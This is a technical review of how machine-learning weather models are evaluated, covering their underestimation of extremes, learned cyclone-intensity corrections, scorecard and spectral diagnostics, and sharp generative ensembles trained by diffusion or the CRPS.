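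Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models*, examined damaging windstorms in Britain. The learned models tended to smooth sharp fronts and had difficulty with the small features that produce the strongest winds. They conclude that learned models cannot yet replace numerical models as the main tool for forecasting such storms, but could add ensemble information using little computation. Learned forecasts of Storm Ciarán similarly had about the right central pressure but winds that were too weak.

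### Record-breaking heat

Learned models also make other extremes too weak. In *Science Advances* in April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast on record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world. According to a summary by Wessel and colleagues, the learned models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were, particularly for heat.

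Wessel and colleagues object that the learned models forecast an average of the possible outcomes, while the numerical model forecasts one of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a record 41°C and an 80% chance of 36°C. The best average forecast is 37°C. In a study of only the days when the record occurred, that forecast will look 4°C too cold, however good it was.

To avoid this problem, the team compared two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind with the IFS ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction, on temperatures over land in 2022. The learned ensembles were an operational version of GenCast, which the team calls WeatherGen, and WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 is based on a design called FGN, which is trained using the CRPS and creates different forecasts through random variations inside the network. The team counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017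 maximum in ERA5 for that place, month and time of day.

In three-day forecasts of records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the raw IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over all lead times, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9–16%, so easily corrected errors largely explain why the raw ensemble missed so many records. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the learned ones.

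These results show that learned models can forecast temperatures above past records without making them too mild. The results cover only one year, and the records are for a particular month and hour, so many of these temperatures were not unusual for the year as a whole. The study also doesn't test record winds. Heatwaves can extend over hundreds of kilometres, so they are much easier to represent on a coarse grid than a cyclone's core.

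### Do learned ensembles make stronger cyclones?

Uncertainty about a storm's position should not make a learned ensemble weaken the storm, since the ensemble's members can place a strong storm in different positions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, it used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For the other 53, from 2025, it used FGN and the operational GenCast, both of which Google had trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses. Each forecast had about 50 members and began 12 hours before the first reported wind.

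The learned ensembles forecast the 2025 tracks considerably better than the IFS ensemble. The team scored each ensemble on the probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN beat the IFS on about 90% of the 41 storms that all three models tracked well enough to compare, and GenCast beat it on 78%. The advantage was smaller in 2021–2023, when GenCast beat the IFS on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

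In 2025, FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest near-surface winds at short and intermediate lead times, compared with the operational analyses on which Google had fine-tuned them. The average peak wind in the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the analyses.

The choice of storms could explain some of this bias. Every storm in the sample became a hurricane, so even a good ensemble would have an average intensity below the actual outcome if it gave some of them a chance of staying weak. But the IFS ensemble had a much smaller bias for the same storms.

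General smoothing is also an unlikely explanation. At the finest scales, GenCast's near-surface winds had almost as much energy globally as the operational analyses, and FGN's had more, yet both models made cyclones too weak. Their storm strengths were closer to those in ERA5 than to those in the operational analyses, which suggests that the original training still influences the models. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance does not prove this.

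The relation between wind and pressure was more realistic. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked all the forecast storms by strongest wind and by lowest pressure, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses. FGN came this close even though its training scores each variable at each place separately and never directly rewards a realistic combination. But a model whose winds were all 30% too low would get the same correlation, so the test doesn't show that the wind is right for a given pressure. The correlation also combines strong and weak storms, so it would be strong even if the relation within each storm were poor.

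### Learning intensity from storm records

Two recent systems forecast storm intensity much more accurately by training on the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS), a worldwide record of tropical cyclone positions and intensities. One corrects the output of an existing weather model, while the other learns from the storm records and global weather data together.

#### AIFS-TC

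Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, left ECMWF's single-forecast AIFS unchanged and trained a correction to its intensity forecasts. A tracking program first finds the storm in the AIFS forecast and reads off its strongest wind, $v_{\text{AIFS}}$. The corrected wind is

$$v = v_{\text{AIFS}} + 0.6\,\bar{g} + 0.4\,\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{c}$ are corrections from two kinds of machine learning model, each averaged over five versions. The first uses decision trees and 112 quantities calculated from the AIFS forecast and from current information about the storm. The second is a neural network that uses 33 of these quantities and also examines the forecast wind, temperature, geopotential and humidity around the storm at four pressure levels. Both learned from storms between 2016 and 2024. A separate set of models corrects the central pressure in the same way.

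The correction requires little specialised work. One scientist set the goal and checked the results, and Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, designed and built the correction in a few hours.

The table compares wind errors on 2025 storms for AIFS-TC, FNV3 (Google DeepMind's cyclone model) and the official NHC forecasts. Errors are in knots, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too weak. Rapid intensification is an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and its two rows cover only the North Atlantic and East Pacific.

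| 2025 storms | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | NHC official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oceans, error | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| All oceans, bias | −28.8 | −1.9 | −4.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific, error | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific, bias | −35.3 | −3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Rapid intensification, error | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| Rapid intensification, bias | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

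The differences in error between AIFS-TC, FNV3 and the official forecasts are not statistically significant. NHC forecasters have a slight disadvantage because they must publish before the AIFS and FNV3 forecasts for the same starting time are ready. But Allen and colleagues retrained AIFS-TC with a 12-hour delay and found no significant change.

AIFS-TC corrects some forecasts more than others. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the raw AIFS was 35 knots too weak on average. Adding 35 knots to every forecast would remove that average bias but still leave cases of rapid intensification about 36 knots too weak. AIFS-TC leaves those cases only 19.5 knots too weak, so its inputs must help it distinguish storms that are likely to strengthen quickly.

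Even the best systems underestimate rapid intensification by about 20 knots. Some bias is inevitable when a study selects cases by their outcome, as with record heat. But the individual errors are also about 20 knots, which shows that these cases remain hard to forecast. Every system underestimated the peak intensity of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025 as a Category 5 storm.

#### Google DeepMind's cyclone model

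In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on WeatherNext Cyclones, the model it had run during the 2025 hurricane season. The FNV3 forecasts in the table came from its cyclone forecasts for that season. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model learned from almost 20 terabytes of global weather data and the IBTrACS records of nearly 5,000 storms. It uses the FGN design and forecasts each storm's track, intensity and wind extent as well as the global weather.

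Google DeepMind reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind extent were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Its average intensity error at three days was around 11 knots, lower than that of HWRF, a specialised American hurricane model with a much finer grid. These figures come from the developers, although staff from NHC and the Met Office contributed to the paper. In independent results for 2025, Allen and colleagues also found that the model was level with the official NHC forecasts on intensity.

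Google DeepMind also says that the model helped NHC forecast Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica. This is compatible with the underestimated peak in Allen and colleagues' example, since a forecast can predict rapid strengthening and still make the storm too weak.

The model works on a grid of about 28 km, and a smaller version on a 111 km grid also performs well, according to Google DeepMind. A 111 km interval is wider than the whole ring of strongest winds in a typical cyclone, so the smaller model cannot represent the core in its gridded winds and must estimate intensity from other information. Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question how its models forecast so accurately at such coarse resolution.

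*NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) offers one possible explanation. It used a numerical model to simulate cyclones in fine detail, and found that processes in the core significantly affect the surrounding weather and that a neural network can detect these effects on larger scales. A coarse map may therefore contain information about a storm's strength even if it misses the strongest winds.

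### Better storm physics or better records?

Most of the improvement in intensity appears to come from training on storm records. AIFS-TC provides the clearest evidence, because it reduces the intensity error by almost two thirds without changing the AIFS forecast, so the winds in the forecast map are as weak as before. Similarly, Pangu-Bayes uses a separate module to estimate intensity from its forecasts. Hu and colleagues attribute its better intensity forecasts to that module, because estimates taken directly from the forecast maps were much less accurate.

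The two evaluations of Google's models on 2025 storms also support this explanation. Chalumeau and colleagues measured storm strength from WeatherNext 2's gridded winds and found it too weak even compared with a gridded analysis. Allen and colleagues used FNV3's intensity forecasts, which were only about 4 knots too weak compared with the best track. The systems are closely related but not identical, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, the better results came from intensity forecasts learned from storm records.

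The correction is learned from records, but it can still reflect physics, because a storm's surroundings affect its strength for physical reasons. It can use that relation only if the weather model forecasts the surroundings well. Forecasters also relied on statistical methods for intensity long before learned weather models existed. Global models that solve the equations of motion have not forecast intensity well either. DeMaria and colleagues note that two of them, the GFS and IFS, usually have larger intensity errors than statistical models that use their forecasts as input.

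A stricter test of storm physics is whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any it has seen. A team led from the University of Chicago trained FourCastNet on a record from which they had removed all hurricanes of Categories 3 to 5. They then gave it the conditions that had led to a Category 5 storm. As *New University of Chicago Study Tests How Well AI Can Forecast* reports, the network repeatedly made the storm too weak, often with a peak of only Category 2. The researchers concluded that such networks cannot forecast events beyond the range of their training data, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*

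The later results on record heat show that this conclusion is too broad, although those records were only for particular places and times of year. The Chicago experiment is still relevant to cyclones, but it used FourCastNet, an early model that weakens even storms like those in its training data. WeatherNext Cyclones and AIFS-TC may not fail the same way. Repeating the test on them, with the strongest storms removed from both the weather data and the intensity records, would show how much they depend on having seen such storms in training.

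## Which scores hide these faults, and which reveal them?

Forecasting centres usually compare a new model with an existing one on a scorecard, a table with hundreds of cells, each for one combination of variable, height, region and lead time. A learned model can score better in most cells and still produce blurred fronts and storms that are too weak, because the cells may all measure the same kind of accuracy.

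### How a scorecard works

Each cell in a scorecard compares two models' scores, averaged over many forecasts. Colour shows which model did better, and a symbol often marks statistically significant differences. In the WeatherBench 2 scorecards, Rasp and colleagues print the RMSE in each cell and use colour for the percentage difference from the IFS.

To test significance, an evaluator subtracts one model's error from the other's for each start date and averages the differences. If the differences have standard deviation $s$ over $n$ independent dates, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. The cell gets a mark if this interval excludes zero. WP-MIP uses 122 start dates, three days apart to keep the forecasts nearly independent. If the differences between two models have a standard deviation of 5%, the interval is ±0.9%, so an average improvement of 1%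 is significant.

A statistically significant difference would probably recur in similar forecasts, but it could come from better-placed weather or from smoother maps. A scorecard covering three variables at five heights, in four regions and at ten lead times, has 600 cells. A model can lower its squared error in most of them at once by weakening unpredictable patterns, so hundreds of winning cells are not hundreds of separate successes.

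Averages over a year also hide individual bad forecasts. Rasp and colleagues plotted the errors of six-day forecasts over Europe throughout 2020. Around 19 March, both the learned models and the IFS did badly. On 11 August, the IFS did badly while the learned models did well, and on some other dates only the learned models did badly.

### What WeatherBench 2 reported besides RMSE

Rasp and colleagues argue that no set of scores can fully describe a good forecast, and they did not intend WeatherBench 2 as a contest with a single leaderboard. Alongside the headline scores, they reported several diagnostics that showed blurring. The benchmark covers forecasts started twice a day throughout 2020, and a repeat with 2018 data changed the models' relative scores very little.

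#### Rainfall in three categories

For rainfall, the benchmark uses a score called SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space). It sorts each day at each place into dry, light or heavy, with light days twice as common as heavy ones among the wet days. The penalty for a wrong category depends on how often the place is dry. Where half of all days are dry, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
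|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

At such a place, a third of days have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. A forecast of light rain every day has an average penalty of ½ × 1 + ⅙ × 3 = 1. Forecasting dry weather every day, or heavy rain every day, also gives 1. Always forecasting light rain therefore has no advantage over any other constant forecast.

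In the earlier example of a town with a 40% chance of 10 mm of rain, squared error favours a forecast of 4 mm. If 10 mm counts as heavy there and 4 mm as light, that forecast has an expected SEEPS penalty of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 0.96 for a forecast of heavy rain.

This difference changed the ranking of rainfall forecasts in WeatherBench 2. The IFS single forecast had the best SEEPS score, and blurrier forecasts, including the IFS ensemble mean, did worse. Rasp and colleagues found the opposite order when they ranked the same forecasts by RMSE.

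SEEPS still compares forecast and truth one grid point at a time, so a misplaced rainstorm can count as two errors. It also treats all heavy rain alike, whether 15 mm or 150 mm fell. The benchmark takes its true rainfall from ERA5, which Rasp and colleagues regard as a placeholder for better data.

#### Bias, spectra and individual storms

Maps of bias showed that GraphCast's wind speeds were too low, increasingly so at longer lead times, although its eastward and northward winds showed no such bias. Rasp and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had difficulty with correlations between the two wind components, but averaging over possible winds would also produce this bias. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM did not show the wind speed bias. Maps of bias cannot reveal errors that cancel over the year, and one year is a short sample. For example, every model was too cold over Siberia in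 2020, when a persistent heatwave occurred there.

In the benchmark's spectra, most learned models lost small-scale energy between six hours and three days, after which the loss levelled off. This timing matches the one to three days over which errors were counted in their training. Geopotential at 500 hPa was an exception, in which the learned models had too much small-scale energy, as Bris did in Storm Poly.

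The case studies made the faults easier to picture. For Storm Alex in October 2020, all the models forecast the strong winds over north-west France well three days ahead. Two days later, a pocket of low pressure became cut off over the English Channel. The IFS forecast this reasonably well, but the learned models tended to forecast a continuous trough from Iceland to England. For Hurricane Laura, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecast the track well but missed the storm's intensity, while NeuralGCM came about as close to ERA5 as the IFS did. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that two storms are only anecdotal evidence.

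### Activity and neighbourhood scores

The simplest way to check whether a low RMSE comes from weakened weather patterns is to measure forecast activity, the standard deviation of a forecast's departures from normal. Suppose two models' forecasts both have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, but one gives weather patterns realistic strength and the other gives them 60% of it. Their mean squared errors are $\sigma^2+s^2-2r\sigma s$, where $\sigma$ is the activity of the real weather, $s$ is the forecast's activity and $r$ is the correlation. These come to 0.80 and 0.64 times the natural variance, so the weaker forecast has an RMSE about 11% lower. The two anomaly correlations are identical, so the weakening that lowered the second model's RMSE can be seen only in its activity, which is 40% lower.

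However, activity is a single total, and large weather systems account for most of it. A model can lose nearly all its small-scale detail while the total barely drops, and random noise can offset that small drop.

Neighbourhood scores instead address the double penalty by allowing small errors in position. A common one is the fractions skill score. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 10 mm of rain, and a neighbourhood size. For the area around each grid point, $F$ is the fraction of points above the threshold in the forecast, and $O$ is the same fraction in the observations. The score is

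$$\mathrm{FSS} = 1-\frac{\sum (F-O)^2}{\sum F^2+\sum O^2}$$

where 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. Imagine a row of boxes in which heavy rain falls in one box and the forecast puts it in the next. With single boxes as neighbourhoods, the score is 0. With neighbourhoods three boxes wide it rises to 0.67, and with five boxes to 0.8. A smooth forecast that spreads the same rain thinly enough never reaches the threshold, so $F$ is zero everywhere and the score is 0 for every neighbourhood size.

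The score depends on the threshold, and a broad area of drizzle can score well if the threshold is low. The score does not account for how wet points are arranged within a neighbourhood, so ten scattered points can score as well as a compact storm of ten points if the neighbourhood is large enough. It also does not compare variables, so it cannot show whether the rain falls where the air is rising.

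### Right for each quantity, wrong for the pair

The CRPS is calculated separately for each value in an ensemble forecast. Rasp and colleagues note that any forecast with the correct distribution for each value minimises it, and an ensemble can achieve that even if the relationships between values are wrong.

For example, two valleys might drain into the same river, each with a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain and a 50% chance of none. A single weather system covers both, so either both get rain or neither does, and the river floods only if both do. Three ensembles could forecast this rain differently. The first has rain in both valleys or neither, as in reality. The second treats the valleys as independent. In the third, it always rains in exactly one valley.

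Every ensemble gives each valley the correct 50% chance. In each valley, the ensemble members miss by 5 mm on average, and the CRPS subtracts 2.5 mm for their spread. The result is 2.5 mm, the lowest possible expected value. Yet the forecast chance of a flood is 50%, 25% or zero, depending on the ensemble.

Multivariate scores can tell these ensembles apart. The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities by replacing the difference between two numbers with the distance between two lists of numbers:

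$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

The variogram score compares the contrast between two quantities with the average contrast in the ensemble. For one pair, in its simplest form, it is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \left(|Y_1-Y_2| - \mathbb{E}|X_1-X_2|\right)^2$$

Evaluators add this up over many pairs and often take the square root of each contrast first. Lower is better for both scores.

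| Ensemble | CRPS in each valley (mm) | Energy score (mm) | Variogram score (mm²) | Forecast chance of flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both or neither | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Valleys independent | 2.5 | 4.3 | 25 | 25% |
| Rain in exactly one | 2.5 | 6.5 | 100 | 0% |

The energy score is less sensitive to errors in correlations than to errors in average values. If it combines wind with pressure, the result also depends on how the evaluator scales their units. The variogram score uses only differences between values, so adding 5 mm to every member's forecast for both valleys would leave it unchanged.

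The variogram score can also detect blur in a single forecast. In the earlier example, a storm of height 10 is equally likely to fall in box A or box B, so the contrast between the boxes is always 10. The smooth forecast of 5 in each box has no contrast and scores 100. A sharp forecast that puts the whole storm in one box scores a perfect 0, even if it picks the wrong box, so the variogram score should be paired with a score that measures position.

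### FengWu: low error and unstable energy

Garg and colleagues combined several such measures to compare ten learned models. They started each model from ERA5 on 30 dates spread over the four seasons. FengWu, a transformer published in 2023, was among the best three models at most lead times, along with AIFS and FuXi, on RMSE for the height of the 500 hPa surface.

The team also tracked the total kinetic energy of the wind and fitted an exponential drift rate $\gamma$ to it. Over a forecast of length $T$, their stability index is

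$$1-\frac{|\gamma|\,T}{\ln 2}$$

A score of 1 means no energy drift, and 0 means the energy halves or doubles. FengWu scored 0.01 and FuXi 0.02, while the other eight models scored at least 0.84. Garg and colleagues say the contrast arises because large-scale patterns dominate the RMSE, while energy drift mainly affects smaller scales.

The table shows their results for some of the models. Spectral fidelity measures how closely the energy at each wavenumber matches ERA5's, where 1 is a perfect match. Effective resolution here is the highest wavenumber with at least half of ERA5's energy, divided by 300. The balance score averages four tests of how well winds, pressures and temperatures fit standard relations. Each pair of numbers gives the values for day 5 and day 15.

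| Model | Spectral fidelity | Effective resolution | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 0.34, 0.08 | 0.05, 1.00 | 0.67, 0.46 |
| FuXi | 0.69, 0.46 | 1.00, 0.86 | 0.54, 0.34 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Atlas | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.40 |

FengWu's spectral fidelity scores mean that its energy at a typical wavenumber was off by a factor of about 20 on day 5 and about 70 on day 15.

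The direction of the energy drift is less clear. Garg and colleagues describe FengWu as losing kinetic energy but attribute its day-15 effective resolution to inflated energy. The stability index cannot resolve this because it leaves out the sign of the drift. Both descriptions could be right if the large scales, which hold most of the energy, weakened while noise built up at small scales.

Thirty dates are a small sample, though the contrast with the other models is very large. PhysMetrics.Weather independently found a severe mismatch between wind and pressure in a full year of FuXi's forecasts, which supports the result for that model. That test did not include FengWu.

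### Can physical scores be gamed?

FengWu's results show that physical measures can also mislead. Its effective resolution rose from almost the worst possible value on day 5 to a perfect 1.00 on day 15, while its spectrum got worse. Garg and colleagues identify the 1.00 as an artefact. The measure requires only that some high wavenumber has at least half the correct energy, so excess energy can meet the requirement as well as real detail can. Spectral fidelity avoids this problem because it penalises excess and missing energy equally.

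The balance score has the opposite weakness, because smoothing can raise it. FengWu's 0.67 on day 5 was the highest of the ten models, and higher than ERA5's score of about 0.55. Real weather contains fronts, jets and storms that depart from balance, so a score well above 0.55 suggests a forecast has too few of them. Kasteleyn and colleagues avoid rewarding perfect balance by subtracting ERA5's imbalance from the forecast's.

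One of Garg and colleagues' main conclusions is that there is a trade-off between realistic detail and physical consistency, but some of this apparent trade-off arises from treating a higher balance score as always better. They infer it from a correlation of −0.86 between spectral fidelity and balance across their ten models. A forecast identical to ERA5 would have a spectral fidelity of 1 and a balance score of only 0.55, lower than Pangu-Weather's. FourCastNet 3 comes close to ERA5 on both measures.

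It does not explain the results for Atlas, a diffusion model from NVIDIA. Atlas had nearly the right energy at each scale on day 15, but its balance score of 0.40 was well below ERA5's. Garg and colleagues conclude that each field had realistic energy while the relations between fields deteriorated, much as in the two-valley example.

Physical tests cannot replace a measure of accuracy. A program could answer every forecast request with ten days of ERA5 data from the same season of a random earlier year. Its spectra and balances would be as realistic as ERA5's, but it would have no skill. Adding white noise to a smooth forecast can likewise repair its spectrum without providing information.

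Checking the correlation with the truth at each scale exposes such noise, but any measure is weaker evidence of realism if developers trained the model on it. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a loss that penalizes errors in the energy at each wavenumber, so the new model's good spectrum shows that the training worked. Wind-pressure balance is a more independent test of the model's realism because the loss does not include it.

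### WP-MIP: the same test for every kind of model

By July 2026, WP-MIP held 31 terabytes of forecasts from ten physical models, six learned models and three hybrids. Its organisers ask for two sets of forecasts, one started from each centre's own analysis and one from ECMWF's, to help separate a model's quality from that of its starting data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that every physical model improved when it started from ECMWF's analysis. The German model's RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's model, so its usually higher error probably comes mostly from its starting state.

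The Canadian and American learned models also had lower errors from day three to day seven when they used ECMWF's analysis. This may be because both were trained on ECMWF analyses and work best with data like their training data, rather than because ECMWF's analysis contains better information.

The first results again show that a model can have a low RMSE and still be physically unrealistic. By day ten, all six learned models had far too little wind energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km, including the Chinese model with the lowest temperature errors. Most learned models also cooled steadily during the forecast, though the German model, the only one not trained on ERA5, did not.

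McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues consider competitive RMSE necessary but not sufficient. They plan to test whether a forecast describes a possible state of the atmosphere, including whether its energy budget closes, which is difficult even for physical models. Operational meteorologists will also judge rainfall forecasts without knowing which model produced them.

### Extreme Weather Bench: scores for particular hazards

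A global average gives little weight to a dangerous storm that covers a small area for a day. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from 2020 to 2024 of heatwaves, major freezes, severe thunderstorm days, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring floods). Where possible, it compares forecasts with weather station measurements, storm reports and cyclone records instead of ERA5.

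The measures differ by hazard. For a heatwave, they include the error in the highest overnight minimum, because people are at greater risk when nights stay hot. For a cyclone, they include errors in the time, place and strength of landfall.

If models are tested only on disasters, one that predicts extreme heat every day will score well on the heatwaves. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. McGovern and colleagues therefore include marginal cases of heat, freezes and thunderstorms, where the weather was less severe, to expose models that predict severe weather too often.

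They compared several learned models, including AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the IFS. The results were mixed:

- **Heat.** All the learned models did well when judged only by RMSE, but their results varied between regions and events. In the deadly heatwave in the Pacific Northwest in 2021, only AIFS beat the IFS on the peak temperature at every lead time, and none beat it on the event's low temperature.
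- **Freezes.** All the learned models had difficulty with the lowest temperatures at longer lead times.
- **Thunderstorms.** The learned models beat the IFS at outlining the areas at risk, but they generally predicted too much risk on marginal days.
- **Atmospheric rivers.** The forecast areas matched ERA5 better than the IFS's did in almost all cases. Errors in the place of landfall were smaller in North America but not in Europe or Australia.
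- **Cyclones.** The learned models mostly had better landfall pressures in the Western Hemisphere, but worse landfall winds throughout the Eastern Hemisphere.

Two of the favourable results need qualification. The thunderstorm test uses an index of conditions that favour severe storms rather than the storms themselves, and a smooth model may forecast those conditions well. The atmospheric river test uses ERA5 as its reference, and the learned models trained on ERA5, which may give them an advantage over the IFS.

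### What makes a forecast good?

McGovern and colleagues base their approach on a 1993 account by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. As they summarise it, a forecast can be good in three ways. It has consistency if it matches the forecaster's best judgement, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps people who use it. Most benchmarks measure only quality.

Smooth forecasts can be consistent in Murphy's sense, which differs from physical consistency, and this partly justifies them. If someone asks for the average of the possible outcomes, a smooth map is the honest answer and squared error is the right way to grade it, but it is a mistake to present that map as weather that could occur.

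Whether the mistake matters depends on the user. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a 35 m/s storm and an 80% chance of a 10 m/s wind. A port would lose $100,000 if the storm hit an unsecured crane, and securing the crane costs $10,000. The average forecast is 15 m/s, so a port that acts only on forecasts above 30 m/s does nothing and loses $20,000 on average. If the port instead receives one sharp forecast, drawn at random from the possible outcomes, it sees a storm forecast and secures the crane 20% of the time, which lowers its expected cost only to $18,000. If the forecast gives the 20% probability, the port can weigh the expected loss against the cost of protection and secure the crane every time, for $10,000.

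A more realistic single forecast is therefore worth far less to this port than a reliable probability. Someone whose costs rise in proportion to temperature may need only the average. Extreme Weather Bench comes closer to reflecting such needs than a global RMSE does, but it still measures forecast quality, through errors in landfall or peak temperature. To measure a forecast's value directly, researchers would need to know what users decided and what those decisions cost.

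## Do sharp generative ensembles answer the criticism?

A learned model can supply the kind of probability the port needs if its developers train it to produce a range of outcomes instead of one best guess. Developers now do this in two main ways, and the resulting forecasts are usually about as sharp as real weather. This largely removes the smoothing that critics faulted in the earlier models, but recent tests suggest that some of the restored detail is random noise.

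### Diffusion

GenCast estimates the probability distribution of the next weather state, given the two latest ones,

$$P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t, X_{t-1})$$

and draws one state from it at random. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, describe how it does this. Each 12-hour step begins with a map of random numbers. A neural network called a denoiser takes this map and the two latest weather states, and returns a slightly cleaner candidate. After repeating this many times, the program adds the final candidate to the current state to get the next one. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting from different random numbers gives a different member of the ensemble.

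To train the denoiser, the developers add noise to ERA5 states and penalise the network's errors in removing it. The penalty is a form of squared error, but it favours a blurred estimate only while the noise is heavy. For example, the earlier storm of height 10 is equally likely to fall in box A or box B, and a noisy candidate might have 7 in A and 1 in B. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, these values give almost no indication of where the storm is, and the best estimate is 5.4 in A and 4.6 in B. If the standard deviation is 5, box A is much more likely, and the best estimate is 9.2 in A and 0.8 in B.

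As the noise decreases, the candidate settles on one outcome, so the finished forecast has a sharp storm in one box. Starting from different random numbers puts the storm in the other box about half the time.

In forecasts for 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, although these are not independent tests. Its spread was also close to the typical size of its errors. Price and colleagues show that GenCast's spectra of humidity at 700 hPa before Typhoon Hagibis closely match ERA5's at lead times of one day and 15 days.

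GenCast's developers also built a version without diffusion, which makes a single best guess at each step, and created an ensemble by perturbing its starting states. Its forecasts were blurred and its spread was too small, but its CRPS was still competitive with or better than that of the IFS ensemble on 82% of the combinations. GenCast beat this version on 99% of them, so diffusion helped, but an ensemble of blurred forecasts can still get a good CRPS.

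### Training on the CRPS

The other method adds random numbers inside a network much like those that make single forecasts. During training, the program runs the network two or more times from the same starting state and scores the results as a group. For $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ of a value that turns out to be $y$, the loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

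ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS (AIFS-ENS) on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), estimated from a small sample. FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's FGN also use the CRPS.

In the two-box example, two blurred forecasts with 5 in each box have an average miss of 5 and no spread, so they score 5 per box. Two sharp forecasts that each put the whole total in a randomly chosen box also miss by 5 on average, but the score subtracts 2.5 for their spread, leaving 2.5 per box. Since lower scores are better, blurring no longer improves the score.

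Models trained on the CRPS also need less compute to produce a forecast than diffusion models do. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* that a diffusion forecast takes 10 to 100 denoising passes, while a model trained on the CRPS needs about as much compute to run as one that makes single forecasts.

The CRPS still scores each grid point separately, as in the two-valley example. On a fine grid, a network trained with this score can therefore produce speckle that has the right range of values at every point but no realistic pattern. To address this, some developers add a spectral CRPS, which scores the strength and position of each wave in the forecast. FourCastNet 3 applies it at every wavenumber its grid can represent. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM applies it only up to wavenumber 80, because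 its equation solver filters shorter waves to keep the calculation stable.

### A year of GenCast forecasts

A realistic amount of small-scale energy could come from real weather patterns or from noise. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested which was the source in GenCast's forecasts in *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*. They compared GenCast's winds at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream, with those of the IFS single forecast and ensemble throughout 2021.

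GenCast's ensemble spread grew much as expected at the scale of ordinary highs and lows, but too slowly at planetary scales. At scales below about 400 km, its kinetic energy spectrum was too flat from the first 12-hour step. Energy at those scales then rose with lead time, whereas it fell in both IFS forecasts.

The team next split the wind into its rotational and divergent parts. For a single wave, the divergent part is the wind blowing along the direction in which the wave repeats, and the rotational part is the wind blowing across it. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average it has equal energy in both parts. At small scales, the energies of the two parts became equal in GenCast but stayed different in the IFS. Pangu-Weather has the opposite fault, since it loses divergent energy faster than rotational energy.

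Gravity waves also contain a lot of divergent motion, so equal energy in the two parts does not prove that the wind is noise. Maps of how sharply kinetic energy changes from place to place are stronger evidence. In ERA5 and the IFS, they show thin lines along the edges of the jet stream. GenCast's map has a grainy texture over much of the globe, which *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* compares to static on an old television.

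Kim suspects that the grain is left over from the diffusion noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team found the same flat spectrum in AIFS-ENS, which does not use diffusion, as well as in four versions of GenCast. Both models do start from random numbers drawn independently at each point, and neither has a loss that scores each scale separately.

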